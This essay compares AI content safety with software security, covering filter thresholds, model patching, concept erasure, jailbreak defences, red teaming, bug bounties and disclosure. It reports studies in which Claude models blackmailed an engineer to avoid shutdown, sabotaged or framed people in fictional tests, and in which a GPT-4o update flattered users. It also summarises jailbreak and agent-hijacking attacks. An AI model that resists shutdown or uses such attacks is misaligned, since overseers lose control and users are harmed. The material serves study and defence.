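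A company that hosts its model can apply different rules in different places, as X did when it geoblocked Grok's image editing. A developer who publishes weights releases the same model everywhere. That developer faces a non-technical choice between building in the strictest country's rules, which makes the model refuse requests that are lawful elsewhere, and leaving the decision to whoever runs the model.

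### Is content control censorship?

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel argue that the way companies describe these choices hides who makes them. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content in an information system by a state or a company. Data filtering, refusal training and output filters all fit this definition. They consider "alignment" a flattering word for the same thing, because it suggests that human values have been identified and the model merely adjusted to them.

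The examples come from more than one political system. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In the months before the 2024 American election, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse even general questions about how to register and vote. ChatGPT also refused to explain lock picking with diagrams like those people freely share on Instagram.

Wang and Göksel attribute the last example partly to the law. American platforms have broad protection from liability for what their users post. AI companies, however, prefer to say that their models create content, because this helps them in copyright disputes. Since a creator may be liable for what it creates, these companies have a reason to refuse anything doubtful. Commercial incentives can also lead a company to allow doubtful content, as Grok's behaviour in January showed.

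Every provider has to decide what its model won't generate. A company that refuses to generate child sexual abuse material is intentionally suppressing content, so it is a censor by Wang and Göksel's definition, and almost nobody wants it to stop. Wang and Göksel accept this, and write that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable". But if the word covers both that refusal and DeepSeek's silence about Tiananmen, calling a restriction censorship doesn't establish whether it is wrong. That requires a further argument about the content, the people it affects and the authority of whoever imposed the restriction.

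The critique does show that security terms describe how well a system enforces a policy, but not whether the policy protects people or keeps them ignorant. In a threat model, a user who tricks DeepSeek into describing the massacre is the attacker, the refusal is a safeguard, and a patch that restores the refusal is an improvement. Those terms are correct here, and they would apply equally well if the policy protected people. Wang and Göksel ask whether jailbreaking is a crime or an act of resistance, and the answer depends on which rule the user broke.

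Their practical proposals don't require anyone to accept the word "censorship". They want companies to publish what they suppress, users to have a way to appeal, and outside researchers to have the funding and legal freedom to measure refusals. Publication would also help testers, who can't tell whether an output broke a policy they don't know.

Suleymanov and colleagues go further and treat the policy as a document that the owner can replace without retraining anything. A health company, for example, could allow general wellness advice and forbid diagnoses. Their system, CourtGuard, retrieves the relevant clauses, then uses one language model to argue that an answer breaks them, another to argue that it doesn't, and a third to decide. With a suitable policy, it detected vandalism on Wikipedia with 90% accuracy. A written policy makes the rules easier to see and argue about, but somebody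 still has to write them.

OpenAI has moved some of its own guidance in the opposite direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's reasoning is that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps firm boundaries, so the company hasn't given up its rules on harm.

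No list of rules can cover every borderline case, so it helps if a model can use judgement. However, relying on judgement makes a security test harder to score. A tester can check whether a model crossed a firm boundary, but to score its judgement, the tester has to decide what good judgement would have been, and two careful testers may disagree.

### Fifty thousand blocked requests

Suppose that everyone agreed on the policy. The company would still have to decide how cautiously to enforce it. Imagine a service that receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the rest, so

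malicious requests blocked = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

legitimate requests blocked = 0.005 × 9,999,000 = 49,995.

The filter stops nearly every malicious request, but about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests are so much more common that even a small error rate blocks many of them. If the company suspended every user whose request the filter blocked, it would punish about 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

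Now suppose the company raises the score at which the filter blocks a request. At this looser setting, the filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others, so it stops 900 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. The strict setting stops 90 more malicious requests but blocks about 45,000 more legitimate ones, or 500 for each additional malicious request stopped. It is worth using only if letting one malicious request through is more than 500 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

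Most people would accept that trade-off, and probably a worse one, if the malicious requests were for sexual images of children, but few would if they were for rude cartoons of a politician. The detector's accuracy is the same in both cases, so further testing of it would not show which setting is right. An engineer can measure how many errors of each kind a threshold produces, but choosing a threshold means deciding how much each kind of error matters, and to whom.

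People affected by a filter's errors also differ in how well they can complain. A scandal over a harmful picture reaches the newspapers, while a nurse who is refused a diagram of a breast examination usually gives up. A company that listens only to complaints may therefore make its filter too strict without learning what it blocked. It could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals.

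Banks face the same numerical problem when they look for fraudulent payments among millions of legitimate ones, but they can ask the customer, who knows whether she made the payment. When a company blocks a cartoon that may or may not be satire, it has no one to ask who could settle the question.

### Security policies are contested too

Security engineers sometimes work from rules that not everyone accepts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in the American state of Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. Prosecutors charged him under the federal law against computer hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that he had not broken that law, because it did not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. Employers and staff also argue about monitoring, and software companies argue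 with antivirus makers about whether an intrusive advertising tool is malware.

Such disputes usually leave the owner's authority intact. However the court read the criminal law, the police department could still forbid private searches of its own database. An image company can also make rules for its service, but the woman in a fake nude, the painter whose style a subscriber copies and the politician in a cartoon all have interests that owning the model doesn't settle. Some of them want stricter rules, while a satirist or an art teacher may want looser ones.

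The rules also differ in how much judgement it takes to apply them. An investigator can enforce the department's ban on private searches by comparing the log with the cases an officer was working on. But if an image company bans indecent pictures and allows art, somebody must decide which of the two each picture is. A security team can often leave the argument about the policy to managers and lawyers and enforce the result, while a content safety team has to settle that argument again every time it labels a test picture or sets a threshold.

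## Can a model be patched?

Once a content safety team decides that a picture breaks its rules, it has to change something so that users can't get similar ones. Elon Musk promised this kind of quick patch for Grok in January.

The bank's password reset form shows why patches usually work for software. The flaw was in one piece of code, which lacked a limit on guesses. The engineer could test the fix by entering six wrong codes. The fix left the rest of the website unchanged, which she could check by rerunning the tests it had passed before. The bank could install the new code on its own server, so every customer got it at once. Real patches sometimes fail to meet one of these conditions, and engineers then treat them as faulty.

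Suppose a company learns that its image model produced a nude when asked for a family on a beach. The company could add a filter rule, retrain the model on similar failures, erase one more concept, or withdraw the model and bring back an earlier version. The table shows whether each repair meets the first three conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how the company released the model. A company that hosts its model can install any of these repairs for everyone, but one that has published the weights can't force users to adopt them.

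| Repair | Does the flaw have a location? | Can the developer test the fix? | Does other behaviour stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter rule | The rule does, but the model keeps the flaw | Yes, for the cases the rule covers | Yes, apart from requests it wrongly blocks |
| Retraining on reported failures | None that an engineer can point to | On similar cases, but others may still fail | Not reliably |
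| Erasing one more concept | Researchers assume so | By name, but other inputs may still work | Often not, and the damage can build up |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer needn't find it | Yes, the old version has a track record | No, everything reverts |

Withdrawing a faulty update is the crudest repair and in some ways the most dependable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do without first finding the cause in the weights. But restoring an older version also removes any improvements the update made, and the older version still has its own flaws.

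The two repairs that change the weights depend on assumptions about where a flaw is. According to the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), concept erasure assumes that each concept occupies a distinct part of the model's internal representation. But erasure damages neighbouring concepts, which suggests that these parts overlap. For retraining, O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. The attacks on unlearned models also suggested this.

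### Security's own complaint about patching

Some security engineers have long doubted that patching achieves much even for software. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, mocked "penetrate and patch", in which a company attacks its own product, finds a hole, fixes it and starts again. Ranum objected that this toughens a product by trial and error without improving its design. If it worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of fixing two or three a month. He preferred email programs such as Postfix and Qmail, which their designers had divided into compartments with limited permissions and which had needed remarkably few fixes.

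Ranum called the related mistake of trying to list everything harmful "enumerating badness". A typical virus scanner of the time listed more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. Listing those 30 and blocking everything else would have been easier, and would also have stopped viruses nobody had seen yet.

A list of erased concepts is a lot like a virus scanner's list. The developer adds a celebrity, an artist or a cartoon character after each complaint, so the list never includes those nobody has complained about yet. It is worse than the scanner's list in two ways. An entry may not cover every instance of its concept, since a model that no longer draws "a bird" may still draw "a red bird". An entry can also damage harmless concepts nearby, whereas adding a virus to a scanner's list rarely stops harmless programs from working.

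Ranum's remedy is hard to apply to a general image model, because people use it to draw things that nobody has listed. It could work for a narrow product, such as an app that draws only kitchens. For a general model, the nearest equivalent to secure design is to leave harmful material out of the training data. This usually still requires a list of what is harmful, such as the terms that O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter looked for, but developers apply the list at an earlier and more effective stage.

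### Erasing a hundred people, one at a time

Most tests of erasure give the method the full list of concepts to erase at the start. In practice, complaints arrive one after another, so a developer has to edit a model that already contains earlier edits. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 one at a time. They then checked whether an automatic detector could still recognise 100 other celebrities they meant to keep in the model's images.

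The detector recognised the celebrities meant to be kept in 70.6% of the original model's pictures. After 100 erasures, that rate fell to 54.4% with SPEED, a newer method, 12.9% with ESD, and 0% with UCE, which edits the model with a single calculation. The rate for the erased celebrities was also 0% with UCE, so a developer who checked only those would have thought that every patch had worked. Some of the older methods also ruined pictures of unrelated scenes. A request for an erased celebrity was supposed to produce an ordinary person, but some models produced noise.

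The algebra shows how small errors add up. UCE adds a change Δ to a matrix *W*, so after 100 erasures the matrix is *W* + Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀₀. For an unrelated prompt with embedding *c*, the result shifts by

Δ₁*c* + Δ₂*c* + … + Δ₁₀₀*c*.

Each edit protects a fixed list of concepts, but the concept *c* may not be on it. Suppose 100 edits each shift the result for *c* by a small length *s*. The shifts add up to 100*s* if they all point in the same direction, but only √100 × *s*, or 10*s*, if they are at right angles to one another.

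Wu and colleagues traced the accumulated error to two causes. Every edit replaces its target with the same phrase, such as "a person", so errors accumulate for prompts that resemble that phrase. The edits also push the results in overlapping directions. Their method, CEASE, leaves the shared phrase unchanged and, when it detects interference, steers each new edit away from the main directions of the earlier ones. After 100 erasures, the detector still recognised 65.9% of the celebrities meant to be kept and 3.5% of the erased ones, down from 88%.

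Repeated erasure therefore doesn't have to ruin a model, at least for a hundred celebrities. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving each newly erased concept its own safe substitute, and tests whether later erasures disturb earlier ones. CEASE's scores, however, come from ordinary prompts that name the celebrity, so they are little guide to how it would withstand an embedding fitted to the erased model. CEASE makes it more likely that other behaviour stays unchanged, but that alone doesn't fix the flaw.

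### Passing the test without fixing the problem

Retraining on reported failures can also fail less visibly, because the model may pass the test that exposed the problem and still have the problem. The clearest evidence comes from research on AI models acting on their own. Anthropic had found that its Claude models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

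Researchers first tried the obvious repair, training the model on about 10,000 generated examples of situations much like the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they kept the same kind of situation but used answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

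A very different set of examples did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model itself was never in the position it faced in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate rose back to 19%.

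Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on situations like the test did not improve the audit results, even when it had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score of those compared. They call training on situations like the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

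Entering six wrong codes is still a good test of the bank's reset form after the repair, because unlimited guessing was the whole flaw. The blackmail scenario, however, was one example of a broader tendency, so once developers had trained on similar scenarios, a good score no longer showed whether the tendency had gone. A developer who retrains an image model on reported prompts faces the same risk, and should keep some failures out of the training data to use as a test.

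The study is limited as evidence about content safety. It concerns what a model does on its own initiative, not whether it gives users forbidden material, and nobody in it tried to defeat the training. An image model also can't learn reasons the way a language model can. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems, including a single known jailbreak. But it is hard for a developer to know whether a reported failure is narrow.

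### From rapid response to classifiers

A developer can repair a filter around the model instead of changing the model itself. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go. They argued that companies should learn to detect new jailbreaks and block them quickly, since nobody had built a model that resisted every jailbreak.

Researchers tested five defences against six known jailbreak strategies, giving each defence a few successful examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy for the defences to learn from. The best defence retrained a small model that screens prompts. After a single example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attempts using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it hadn't learned from by a factor of more than 15. Without the imitations, the average success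 rate across both kinds of attempt was 12% instead of about 1.3%.

Another defence matched patterns of characters, as a virus scanner does. It blocked repeats of the same strategies well but did much worse on the variants. Ranum's criticism of lists applies to this defence more than to the retrained filter, which could generalise to some attacks that nobody had listed. But Peng and colleagues chose all the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired filter and adapted to it. They acknowledged that someone who knew how the system responded might exploit it. They also assumed that a company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which it must do before it can block the strategy behind it.

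Anthropic developed the idea further in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written "constitution", which lists permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. One filter checks the user's prompt, while another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the company edits the constitution and retrains the filters. Listing permitted content partly follows Ranum's remedy, and Sharma and colleagues found it essential for avoiding needless refusals.

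In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real requests and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. When testers tried to break an early version, one of them appeared to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was an ordinary software bug, which engineers could locate and fix. It let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer.

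Later testing found flaws that another rule would not have fixed. The filters checked the prompt and the answer separately, and some attacks looked harmless in either one alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced them with one filter that checks both together. This took 50% more computing, so they added a first check that needs little computing and sent only suspicious conversations to the larger filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activations.

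The table shows their results. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer giving at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | High-risk flaws per 100,000 test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
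| Cheap check, then larger filter | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the original's 0.38% and reports a fall of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the redesign explains little of that fall. The figures also include any requests that the filters were right to refuse. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the filters added 23.7% before and about 1% after.

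The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one high-risk flaw in the final version in about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if queries were independent. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the final version. Experts outside the paid testing programme found such jailbreaks for the version with two filters, using automated tools and substantial effort.

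These filters are the closest thing to a software patch among the repairs to a model. A company can replace a separate filter without changing the model's weights. It can also run the new filter on real traffic before letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month, and count how many requests it would refuse. The probe is a partial exception, because it reads one model's activations and needs retraining when the company changes the model. The results also concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a company can write down fairly clearly what to forbid. It would be harder to write a constitution for indecent pictures, because people disagree about where art ends.

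### Updates that nobody announces

Quick repairs create a problem for researchers. Rando and colleagues note that developers often respond to a newly reported attack by adding a filter or training the model against it, and often don't announce the change. They accept that these updates clearly benefit users, who are safer even if they don't know about the change.

Suppose one team attacks a chatbot in March and succeeds 40% of the time, and another team tries a different attack in June and succeeds 10% of the time. The March attack may be stronger, or the company may have repaired the chatbot in April. If the second team repeats the March attack and it fails, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has fixed the flaw. They also may not know whether the company changed the model or only a filter around it.

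Software users can usually look up which version of a program they have, and researchers can keep an old copy to test. A company that hosts its model could offer something similar by numbering every change to the whole system and giving researchers access to dated copies. It could do this without revealing how its filters work, but it would have to keep old, weaker versions running, which costs money and requires some control over who can use them.

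### Copies the developer can't reach

Developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Researchers can test exactly the same model years later, but so can anyone looking for flaws to exploit. OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

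The developer can publish a corrected version, but somebody has to choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written partly by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, warns that a flaw in one popular model can spread to the many products built on it, with no guarantee that their makers will adopt a fix. A responsible company with such a product has good reason to update it, just as users of most software install patches because the flaws could hurt them.

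The person who controls a copy of a released model may want the flaw that lets it produce harmful content. Someone who makes nude pictures of a neighbour has no reason to install a version that refuses. He can keep the old file, and nobody else can change it. For the purpose of preventing misuse, a released model therefore can't be patched, however good the correction is. The developer can only try to make later releases safer.

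The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing the old model file from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Determined people can still get a copy from someone who saved one.

### Why companies should patch anyway

Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) replied to Ranum's essay from within the security field. It defended the practice as essential because companies can't redesign everything they already use, and a known hole is dangerous until it is closed.

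The argument is stronger for generative models, because nobody yet knows how to design a general model that can't produce harmful output. Refusing to patch until someone does would leave every published jailbreak working. Most misusers also give up easily, as the plain requests to Grok suggest, so a patch can prevent a great deal of harm even if it doesn't stop experts. If 500 people an hour copy a jailbreak from a forum, blocking it after two hours instead of two days reduces the number of uses from 24,000 to 1,000. The expert who wrote the jailbreak may find another, but each new one takes time and work.

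How much a company can rely on rapid response depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues think it may not be enough where a single output can do serious damage. It works better where an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, as somebody developing a weapon probably would, because the company has time to notice and step in. They add that it would help if people tend to test a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. A company could check its own records to see how often people do this.

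## Do red teams, bug bounties and disclosure rules carry over?

A company can block a jailbreak quickly only if it hears about it. Software companies learn about flaws by hiring people to attack their systems, paying outsiders who report weaknesses, and agreeing with independent researchers on when to publish findings. AI developers have borrowed all three practices, and each has changed in the process.

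### What a red team tests

By the 1960s the American military was using "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union in exercises (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). A blue team played the United States. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. Suppose a bank's red team tricks an employee into revealing a password, then copies dummy records for two weeks. The bank learns that the trick worked and, more usefully, that nobody noticed the copying.

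Khlaaf objects that AI companies use "red teaming" to mean something different from what it means in security. Their testers probe a model for harmful output and the developer updates the model later, which doesn't measure how ready anyone is to fight off an attack. She thinks the work is closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. She also thinks that using a security term without the rigour it implies can give people false assurance.

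An image company could run a red-team exercise closer to the term's original meaning. Testers would open ordinary accounts and request forbidden pictures for a month without telling the staff who monitor accounts. The company would learn how long those staff took to notice and whether they suspended the right people, which testing the model alone would not show.

### Six exercises and a hundred papers

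Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises that developers or event organisers had described publicly. Five covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where the public tested several models. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, and no developer decided against releasing its model.

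A developer can repair a model before release, so that isn't damning in itself. But the reports often left out details of the repairs, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the repairs had worked. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. In one of them, the developer released all 38,961 attacks. None of the reports gave the full cost, which makes it hard for an outside organisation to know whether it could afford to run a similar exercise.

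The results also depended on who did the testing. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. Experts had more time, and two of the reports mention six or seven months of testing before release. Employees may never recommend blocking their own company's product, and outsiders who might recommend it often can't make it happen.

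Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, but they don't dismiss the practice itself. In each of the six cases, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their evidence is limited to what companies had chosen to disclose by early 2024.

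They then sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each tested. In 69, people could reasonably disagree about whether the output was harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 dealt purely with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. They conclude that researchers put too much effort into disputed harms. But the sorting is open to dispute, because it counts phishing material as unacceptable in any context, although a phishing email can have exactly the same wording as an honest one.

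Their main proposal is a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should say how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should say who will make the repairs and how the repairs will be checked. Setting the risk limit in advance is the most useful step, because a company that sets it afterwards can decide that whatever the testers found was acceptable.

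### Microsoft's experience

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of red teaming from inside a company. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. The team plans each operation by naming a system, an actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a criminal or an ordinary user who gets harmful output by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse, even if the output is the same.

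Two of their case studies show how much the term "red teaming" now covers. In one, testers found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach the company's internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In the other, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

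The video flaw belonged to a known class, and engineers could find and fix it. Any harm from the pictures of secretaries and bosses lies in the proportions across many of them, since no single picture is wrong. Somebody has to decide which proportions would be acceptable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with harmful output in general. When a prompt produces harmful output, the team may not know why it worked or how often that prompt or a similar one will work again. People may also disagree about whether the output is harmful. Ordinary security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is fairly easy to assess.

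The team's experience with attacks matches the threat reports on real misuse. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when they came through the image input. In other operations, the testers combined several weaknesses across a whole product to extract private user data. This is close to conventional penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system.

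Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, the cycle Marcus Ranum mocked. They aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker, and don't expect to make a system unbreakable. Their paper is an account of their own work. It includes five case studies but doesn't report how many problems the product teams fixed. It is good evidence about the kinds of problems testers meet, but it can't show how much safer the products became.

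### The people who do the testing

Testing a model for violent or sexual output can distress the tester, which is unlikely when a security tester copies dummy records from a bank. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares AI testers with content moderators, who have reported mental health problems, including post-traumatic stress disorder, long after leaving the job. According to the paper, there is little direct research on AI testers, so the comparison suggests a risk but doesn't show how large it is.

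AI testing may also harm the people who do it in a way that moderation doesn't. A moderator judges material that others have made, while a tester has to imagine the abuse and try to bring it about. The paper calls this skill an "antagonistic imagination". For example, someone testing a chatbot may spend an afternoon writing as a person who wants to hurt a child.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends "de-roling", a deliberate routine for stepping out of a role after playing it. It also recommends more job security, which many testers lack. A tester who fears losing her contract may not ask for a break. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* complains that the industry often outsources this work to contractors in developing countries.

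Software can spare testers some of the exposure by generating prompts, scoring answers or blurring pictures. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation heavily but still want people involved, partly because only a person can tell whether an output would be disturbing. They say that testers need mental health support and a way to disengage. With better automatic judges, people would have to see fewer pictures, but someone would still have to check the judges.

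### What companies will pay for

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. It needs a rule for which reports qualify, to avoid disputes over payment. In 2023, Khlaaf doubted that bug bounties would transfer to AI harms. The scoring systems that security teams use to rank reports measure vulnerabilities, and she pointed out that the scores are subjective even for those.

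The companies drew their own boundaries, and content mostly fell outside them.

| Programme | Examples of what it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Conventional security flaws | Harmful model output |
| Google, 2023 | Attacks that change a victim's account, theft of a secret model | Jailbreaks in the user's own session |
| Google, 2025 | Similar attacks, for up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks and alignment problems |
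| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked AI agents, ways around account bans | General jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak, for up to $50,000 | Everything outside a fixed challenge |

OpenAI explained in 2023 that problems with what a model says are not discrete bugs with a direct fix. Google's bug bounty rules that year depended on who is harmed. A finder can claim a reward for showing that an attacker's hidden instructions make a victim's AI assistant change the victim's account, but not for showing that a user can get the model to produce forbidden content in their own session. Google also excluded harmful answers already available online.

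Microsoft uses similar reasoning in its severity classification for AI flaws. It rates a manipulated answer that affects other users as more severe than one that only the attacker sees.

A rule that requires a victim among the company's users works well for stolen data but badly for intimate pictures. A man who makes a nude picture of his neighbour does it in his own session, so the rule will miss her.

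Google excluded jailbreaks from the separate AI bug bounty programme it launched in 2025. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company said it didn't believe a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants people to report these issues through a button in the product and include details of the model and the context, but it doesn't pay for those reports.

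There is a reasonable case for not paying for each report of a harmful answer. Engineers may learn little from a single report, but thousands of unpaid ones can show them which kinds of failure are common. Paying for each one could also become very expensive. Suppose a company offered $500 for any prompt that produced a forbidden picture, and a practised tester needed 100 minutes to find one. The tester could earn $300 an hour indefinitely, and the company would soon be paying for minor variations on flaws it already knew about.

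In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers ways to evade account suspensions, so it pays people to test the monitoring that a hosted service depends on. It still excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the company wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

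Even the problems the bounty program accepts don't behave quite like software bugs. A report that an attacker's text can hijack somebody's AI agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that hijacks one agent in ten wouldn't qualify, yet a criminal who sent it to 10,000 people with agents would control about 1,000 of those agents.

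### Why biology qualifies

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in one area, biosafety. In July 2026 it turned an earlier contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). To win it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge the company set in advance.

The jailbreak formula shows what a fixed challenge changes. An ordinary jailbreak is any input *p* for which a judge calls the output harmful. For a universal one, let *q*₁ to *q*ₖ be the questions in the challenge. The tester needs a single method *p* such that

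*J*(*M*(*p*, *qᵢ*)) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

The judge now marks answers to a short list of known questions, using a marking scheme that experts can write in advance. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help people make biological weapons, so the company and the tester are unlikely to argue about whether a successful attack is harmful. Successful attacks are also rare enough to be worth a large reward, judging by the tests of Anthropic's comparable filters.

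A company could set up something similar for nudity by publishing a precise definition and a fixed list of requests, which would give it a clear test for a win even if people disagreed about the definition. Wins wouldn't be rare, though, at least until its safeguards improved. A fixed list also gives testers no reason to look for dangers that aren't on it.

The biology programme is closed in other ways too. Testers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for a method for getting a model to help with weapons, but it means the public must rely on OpenAI to report how many people have succeeded.

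### Telling the maker first

Someone who finds a flaw in software can publish it at once, which helps criminals as well as users, or tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and both sides publish after a deadline. The deadline gives the maker time to prepare a patch and a reason to hurry. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90.

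Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it has already worked for some flaws in AI models. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to print passages from its training data, using only black-box access. They told OpenAI in August, waited 90 days and published in November. The disclosure rules from software security suited this case because one company ran the affected service and could change it for everyone.

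Disclosure rules often fit jailbreaks less well than software bugs. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the finder has to decide whom to tell, and each company may have a different reporting form or none. If one of the models has published weights, its developer can't repair the copies people already have, however long the finder waits before going public. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting what red teams discover. In one of their six cases, Anthropic was still piloting a process for telling others about risks to national security.

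*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It uses the word "flaw" so that reports can cover harmful or biased behaviour as well as security holes. People who find flaws would fill in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of problems and promise not to punish finders who follow the rules. Since a flaw in one model often appears in others, a central body would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

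The central body is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an individual researcher can't easily notify a dozen companies and the firms that build products on their models. Deciding what counts as a flaw would still be difficult. A form can record that a model drew a politician in a humiliating pose, but the recipient still needs a policy for deciding whether to act on it.

### Protection for the tester

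Outside researchers also risk being sued or losing their accounts, because a company's terms of service may forbid the requests a tester has to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warns that a developer could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, to sue someone who used a model in an unintended way. It is unclear how far the law would support such a claim.

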